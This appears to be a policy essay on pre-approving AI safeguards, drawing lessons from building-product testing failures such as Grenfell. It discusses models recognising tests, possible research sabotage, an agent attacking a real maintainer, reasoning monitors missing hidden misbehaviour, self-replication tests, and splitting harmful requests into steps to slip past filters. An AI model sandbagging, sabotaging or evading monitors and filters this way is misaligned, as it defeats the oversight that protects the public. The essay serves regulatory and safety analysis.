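Arconic and Kingspan relied on good test results and withheld bad ones. The Grenfell inquiry recommended that manufacturers give the regulator the full testing history of any product it certifies. Such a duty is weak if nobody checks compliance. Arconic's contract with the British Board of Agrément already obliged it to disclose any test data it had, but the Board did not learn of the failed cassette test until November 2018, more than a year after the fire. It would be safer to have laboratories register every test before running it, so that a missing result would be noticeable.

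A register also shows how many attempts it took to get a pass. If a wall has a 20 per cent chance of passing because of small variations in the fire and the materials, a manufacturer who tests it five times has a 67 per cent chance of at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵). The rules can allow repeat tests without rewarding luck. In the European test that Arconic used, the laboratory averages the results from three specimens. If the average misses the required standard, the laboratory can test two more specimens, discard the highest and lowest of the five results and average the remaining three.

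But a full history would not have exposed Celotex, because the register would have contained the same incomplete description of the wall. A register can also leave out what people learned from a failure. After Kingspan's test in December 2007, BRE officially held that the wall as a whole had failed, but the inquiry accepted evidence that a BRE employee had told Kingspan unofficially that the insulation itself was burning badly.

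AI developers test their models constantly during development, so a register of every trial would be enormous, and reviewers could easily miss an important failure. A regulator could instead ask for complete results only from the tests that a company cites when it decides to release a model, and from any other test of the same risk with a markedly worse result. A company could still run a test privately first and register it only once it expected to pass.

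### Unannounced and realistic tests

Surprise inspections stop people from preparing specially for a test. An inspector could buy K15 from a builders' merchant without telling Kingspan, and a vehicle regulator can measure a car's exhaust on an ordinary road. For AI, this requires that the developer not know the questions in advance and that the model be unable to detect that it is being tested. A regulator can keep a new set of questions secret and replace it after use, but preventing the model from detecting the test is much harder.

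There has been some progress in making tests realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment that produced records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. AISI had used its method to check whether three Anthropic models, including a preview of Opus 4.5, would deliberately sabotage research, and found no sabotage. It cautioned that a sophisticated model might sabotage work only when confident of success, and that the method might not detect such sabotage.

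Evaluators can't assume that a test environment that convinces one generation of models will convince the next. By October 2026, Järviniemi and colleagues had to leave GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction of the July incident because it suspected a simulation too often. Their reconstruction was a different kind of test from Souly's, so the two don't show that a single method became less convincing over time.

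Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The most realistic test of an agent would use the real internet, where its mistakes affect real people. Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer under such conditions. Evaluators therefore have to isolate their tests from the internet, but the imitation websites they use instead give the model clues that it is being tested.

### Checks after release

An outside tester with an ordinary customer account could repeat a sample of the approved tests on the public version of a model. If the approved version blocked 99 per cent of the requests and the public one blocked 90, a few hundred attempts would usually show the difference. This would catch a developer that had given evaluators a stricter filter, or one that had later loosened the filter without thinking about the approval. The developer must not be able to identify the tester's account, or it could treat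 that account differently.

Rare behaviour is much harder to find in this way. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, a tester who examines 10,000 sessions has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. For a 95 per cent chance, the tester would need to examine about 300,000. Reviews on that scale are possible if machines do most of the reading. When Anthropic searched its evaluation records for further break-ins of the kind it had disclosed, Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged and found no other case as serious. Searching customers' conversations in the same way would raise privacy questions, and a regulator would have to decide whether to trust a developer's model to check that developer's products.

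Checks after release also come too late for some harms. Unlike a car, a model can't be recalled once thousands of people have downloaded its parameters. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, a regulator could require the developer to keep an exact copy of the version that passed, including its filters and settings. Investigators could then run that copy alongside the version on sale to see what had changed.

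## Which AI safeguards could be approved in advance, and on what terms

A regulator that publishes a deemed-to-satisfy solution for AI must expect it to go out of date quickly and some developers to look for loopholes in it. If the regulator publishes none, its small staff has to judge every safeguard from first principles. Writers on AI regulation disagree about which problem is worse and how soon regulators should start writing specific instructions.

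### The debate over principles and rules

Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad principles under close oversight, and they consider each requirement separately. They ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear what conduct would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how far developers' interests match the public's. They then ask who knows enough to write the rule and can revise it fast enough.

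They applied these questions to nine safety practices from a UK government list. Rules on what developers must report could already be quite specific, because regulators know what information they want. Rules on security fell in the middle of the scale from general to specific. For misuse, they thought standards should set an objective, such as a level of resistance to jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering requests it should refuse), and let developers choose the technique.

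The best argument against early rules is that they can keep developers using an inferior method. Developers long taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on human feedback, but research in 2024 suggested that altering a model's internal representations of harmful behaviour might work better. A rule requiring the older method would have given developers less reason to try the newer one.

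The main reply is that regulators lack the expert staff that close oversight needs, and may never write the later rules. For example, Australia had no deemed-to-satisfy provisions for weatherproofing the walls of apartment blocks until 2022. Rules also don't always become more specific with experience. Schuett and colleagues point out that American nuclear regulators started with specific rules and began moving towards principles in the 1990s, although those regulators initially knew more than the industry did.

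Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could learn from safety cases which practices work on the most capable models, then turn those practices into precise rules for later models of similar capability. A company that reached today's frontier in two years' time could follow those rules instead of writing a new safety case.

But the later model would be released when attackers know more tricks and better software lets the same model do more. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also doubt that safety is a property of a model. A capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weak model that has such knowledge could be far more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop frontier AI, for instance those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

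Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants binding rules now. Its August 2026 blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks and update them periodically. No update could reduce the margin of safety. The rules would cover only companies that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. They would end after nine years unless Congress renewed them.

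ARI argues for standards because companies can now rewrite their own commitments at will and the federal government, according to ARI, regularly prevents releases on criteria it doesn't specify. Clear rules would improve on both. But a regulator can't enforce an adequate minimum without knowing what is adequate. To replace an old safeguard with a better one, the regulator would also have to show that the margin of safety had not fallen. Nobody can measure that margin precisely for misuse, so a cautious official might keep the old safeguard.

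Other critics fear that any list would protect the largest companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that big technology firms help shape the rules that govern them and so "convert public fears into private moats". A leading developer might persuade a regulator to list its own filter. Smaller rivals would then have to license that filter or prove that theirs worked equally well.

A requirement for a full safety case could burden those rivals even more, just as small builders would suffer most if Australia abolished its deemed-to-satisfy provisions. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) predicts that proportionate rules and shared supervisory services will narrow but not close the gap between large and small developers. It also argues that laboratories must not write the rules used to judge them. In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, Yoo (2026) prefers voluntary standards because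 users can choose between them and they can change faster than law, though he admits that industry can capture them too.

All these arguments depend on which safeguard the regulator has in mind. Few people would object that a published encryption standard freezes innovation, but a published method for keeping a model under control would win little trust.

### Four tests for advance approval

The failures in building suggest four conditions that a safeguard should meet before a regulator approves it in advance:

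- Engineers understand how it works. A Class 0 rating described a surface, but officials relied on it without understanding how the whole wall would burn.
- Someone can measure its effect, and the measurement reflects the danger.
- It depends little on the model's capability, so a more capable model doesn't quickly make the approval worthless.
- People would notice a failure and could reverse it. Rot stayed hidden in New Zealand's walls for years, and England is still replacing dangerous cladding.

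| Safeguard | Understood? | Measurable? | Independent of capability? | Failure noticeable and reversible? | Approve in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored parameters | Yes | Yes, by inspection | Mostly | Not reversible | Yes, with alarms |
| Access control | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Yes, for narrow uses |
| Misuse filters | Partly | Yes, for known attacks | No | Partly, if the developer hosts the model | Briefly, with a test for every model |
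| Monitoring of written reasoning | Partly | Partly | No | Often not noticeable | No |
| Safeguards against loss of control | Poorly | Poorly | No | Possibly neither | No |

Encryption is a good candidate for advance approval because its strength doesn't depend on the model and inspectors can check it beforehand. Yoo describes an automated driving standard that separates 23 attributes inspection can verify from six that only real-world use can demonstrate. Most of what matters about encryption falls in the first group.

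The computers that run an encrypted model have to decrypt it, and a more capable model might help an intruder find a flaw in those computers' software. No one can undo a theft, because the thief keeps a copy. A regulator should therefore approve encryption only for stored parameters, as Appendix 4 of the EU Code does, and require an alarm for any unexpected use of the keys.

Access control includes identity checks on customers, which examine the person rather than the model. Clymer and colleagues note that evaluators need to test a given set of identity checks only once, so one good study could serve many releases. But restricting access is worth less if people can get the same help elsewhere. In October 2026 AISI reported on whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, vetting users of the original tool may only delay people without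 access. Closing a dishonest customer's account also doesn't undo what the customer has already learned.

Misuse filters are harder to approve because they consist partly of trained models whose mistakes nobody can list. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The system runs a more compute-intensive check only on exchanges that a lighter one has flagged, and it includes probes that examine the main model's internal activity. A probe trained on one model may need retraining for the next, so a regulator can't assume that the same design will work equally well on both.

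Evaluators can measure how hard a filter is to defeat, how many harmless requests it blocks and how much computing power it uses. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Approval of a filter should therefore depend on a test result for each model as well as its design.

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer or act, and a developer can have a monitor, either a person or another model, read these notes for signs of misbehaviour. Evaluators can plant examples of misbehaviour in the notes and count how many the monitor catches, but this doesn't measure misbehaviour that never appears there. If the monitor catches 95 per cent of the misbehaviour that appears in the notes, but half of all misbehaviour never does, it catches 47.5 per cent of the total.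 Training a model not to write worrying notes could make this worse, because the model might learn to misbehave without writing about it. A regulator could require developers to keep the notes for investigators, but shouldn't treat notes that show no misbehaviour as proof of safety.

Safeguards against loss of control fail all four tests. Developers still lack well-established methods for proving that these safeguards work. Models' success rate on AISI's self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, though AISI had not seen models try to replicate themselves spontaneously. A regulator could approve particular components, such as a tested backup power switch, but the developer would still have to prove that the whole arrangement works.

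### The terms of a listing

Each entry in a regulator's published list of approved safeguards (a "listing") should begin with an objective, so that anyone can challenge a safeguard that follows the listing's wording but defeats its purpose, as Kingspan's foil test did with the rule it was meant to meet. The broad performance requirement should stay in force and take precedence over the listing.

A listing's scope needs to cover at least the model's capability tier, who can use the model and how, and which tools it has. Buhl and colleagues recommend that a safety case specify which later changes it covers and which require an update. A listing needs to do the same, because otherwise each developer would decide whether its own changes mattered.

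The required test should be harder than ordinary use. Google DeepMind, in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, proposes giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards, or even loosening them, to compensate for the greater effort a real attacker might make. It also recommends separating the red team from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

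The listing also needs an expiry date, so that it can't stay in force just because nobody reviews it, as Class 0 did. Developers should have to report failures to the regulator within days, even if they have already fixed them, because other companies may be using the same design.

Suspending a listing needs its own rules. *Who Can Say No?* recommends setting out in advance what evidence a supervisor needs to order a stop and how long the stop lasts. Only an independent body could extend a short emergency stop, companies would have a right to a fast appeal, and the supervisor would record its decisions not to act. The last rule might have exposed the long inaction over cladding in England. ARI proposes that emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The regulator should need less evidence to suspend a listing than to stop a model, because suspension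 is less drastic and still lets a developer prove that its own safeguards work.

Finally, the regulator needs a way to add good alternatives to the list. It might consider one after independent reviewers had accepted it for three models from at least two developers, which would give some protection against a design that works only for the developer that invented it. That developer may prefer to keep a better filter secret, so the regulator might have to offer something in return for disclosure, such as priority in the queue for reviews.

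### A listing for a misuse filter

The following listing is invented, and its numbers only show how the terms would work together.

| Term | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Prevent novices from getting substantial help with a biological attack |
| Scope | Models in the middle of three biology tiers, hosted by the developer, with no customer retraining, web search or ability to run programs |
| Safeguard | A filter that reads each answer together with the conversation, and that the developer can update within a day |
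| Test before listing | 60 skilled testers, who know the design, each attack the filter for 100 hours, and none finds a universal jailbreak |
| Test for each model | At most 10 of 1,000 secret attack prompts succeed, and the filter blocks at most 50 of 10,000 harmless biology questions |
| Expiry | Six months |
| Reporting | Within two days of finding a serious failure |
| Suspension | Immediate if a reproducible attack exceeds the limit; after 72 hours only an independent panel can extend it |
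| Adding alternatives | After acceptance for three models from two developers |

A universal jailbreak is a method that gets the model to answer almost any forbidden question. If all 60 testers fail to find one, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of equally skilled people would succeed in 100 hours (1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049). That still allows almost 50 successes among 1,000 such people, and if just one of them published the method, others could use it.

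Another developer releases a model in the same tier, also hosted and without tools, and installs the listed filter. In the test, seven of the 1,000 attack prompts succeed and the filter blocks 32 harmless questions. The developer can therefore use the deemed-to-satisfy route and doesn't need a full safety case for this risk. If 14 prompts had succeeded, the developer would have had to improve the filter or prove in some other way that the model was safe enough, even though it had copied the approved design exactly.

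The developer doesn't have to show that its model resembles an earlier one. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it will be hard to define a new model in law, because companies constantly retrain, combine and adapt existing ones. This listing largely avoids the problem, because a developer can run the automatic test after every update and only has to check that the model is still within scope.

Three months later, the developer gives the model tools to search the web and run programs. The listing doesn't cover this new version, whatever its test score, so the developer has to propose an alternative solution with its own safety case. The developer can keep offering the version without tools under the listing.

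Giving a model tools can matter a great deal in biology. AISI found that models with web access could retrieve DNA sequences from online databases without being told which ones to look for, though in late 2025 they still struggled to complete the design of a plasmid, a small circle of DNA used in genetic engineering.

An agent can also split a task into steps that look harmless. If the filter catches 99 per cent of complete dangerous requests, 1 per cent get through. But if an agent divides a request into 20 steps and the filter has an independent 10 per cent chance of catching each one, the chance that it catches none is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. The original test could not detect this weakness because it included only single conversations without tools. The developer might add a second filter that examines the whole sequence of actions, and that filter could later get its own listing.

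**Someone publishes a new attack.** In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Suppose a comparable technique appears four months into the listing and gets 400 of the 1,000 attack prompts past the filter. The first developer to notice reports it within two days. The regulator repeats the test, suspends the listing and warns every company that uses the design. Those companies can no longer rely on the design as a deemed-to-satisfy solution, but they must still meet the performance requirement.

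Developers then have to install a corrected filter that passes the test, prove that another safeguard works, or limit answers about dangerous biology to vetted users. The new test must include variations on the attack, since a filter trained on the published examples may detect few others.

Clymer and colleagues propose that a developer show in advance that risk would stay within its limit for at least a month even if the safeguards suddenly stopped working. Suppose the limit is 10 in 100,000 a year, and the risk is 0.3 in 100,000 a month with a working filter and 5 in 100,000 a month without one. One month without the filter would bring the year's total to 5 + (11 × 0.3) = 8.3 in 100,000, which is within the limit, but two months would bring it to 13 in 100,000 and exceed the limit.

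Even a month is probably too long for the most dangerous topics. The calculation spreads the risk evenly over time, but a published attack would attract people who want to use it before the developer fixes it, and they could save hundreds of answers in a day. The developer should block those topics immediately and use the remaining time to repair the filter.

### Whether a list would be worth the trouble

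Short expiry dates remove much of the certainty that makes deemed-to-satisfy solutions useful. A developer that starts training a model in January under a six-month listing can't know whether the listing will still be in force when it releases the model in September. The regulator could reduce this uncertainty by fixing the objective and the form of the test for several years, changing only the attack prompts and the pass mark at each renewal, and announcing new pass marks a few months ahead. Developers would then know what kind of evidence to prepare. A listing for encryption could last much longer, perhaps three years, and the regulator could suspend it if somebody found a flaw.

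Frequent renewal also takes up reviewers' time. Suppose a full misuse argument takes ten reviewer-weeks to assess and a listed filter takes two, so each model that uses the listing saves eight. Suppose also that writing the listing takes 60 reviewer-weeks and each renewal takes 30. If ten models a year use the listing and it is renewed twice a year, the regulator saves 80 reviewer-weeks and spends 60 on renewals, a net saving of 20 a year. It would take three years to recover the time spent writing the listing. With renewals every three months, the regulator would spend 120 reviewer-weeks a year on renewals, 40 more than the listing saves.

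Listing encryption looks far more worthwhile on the same assumptions. If checking it against a list saves nine weeks per model, seven models are enough to recover the 60 weeks spent writing the listing, and renewals are rare. The filter listing could still be worth having if developers valued the certainty highly, or if comparing many similar filters helped reviewers spot weak ones. But saving reviewers' time is not a strong reason to write it while few models qualify.

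Publishing a listing also tells attackers what to expect, and Yoo warns that disclosing protections can give them a roadmap. This matters little for encryption, because a good cipher remains secure when an attacker knows the method but not the key. A filter has no comparable secret, so the regulator should publish the objective, scope and pass mark but withhold the attack prompts and the exact settings. Withholding these details also prevents outside researchers from criticising them. Giving the testers full knowledge of the design is a better protection, because the filter then has to withstand people who already know what a leak would reveal.

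Secrecy also can't remove the danger of a shared flaw. If many developers use the same filter, a flaw in it affects all of them, as it would with a widely used construction method. Listing two or three different filter designs would limit the damage, but the regulator would have to test and renew each of them.

The small number of developers also weakens the case for a list. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, few enough for a regulator to get to know each one's systems through safety cases. With so few firms, one or two could also dominate the drafting of the list.

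The case for listing safeguards is stronger behind the frontier, because as more companies reach a level of capability that reviewers already understand, each listing covers more models and draws on more experience. A regulator could therefore begin by listing encryption for all developers, require safety cases for misuse at the frontier, and write its first filter listing for a lower capability tier that dozens of models have already reached.
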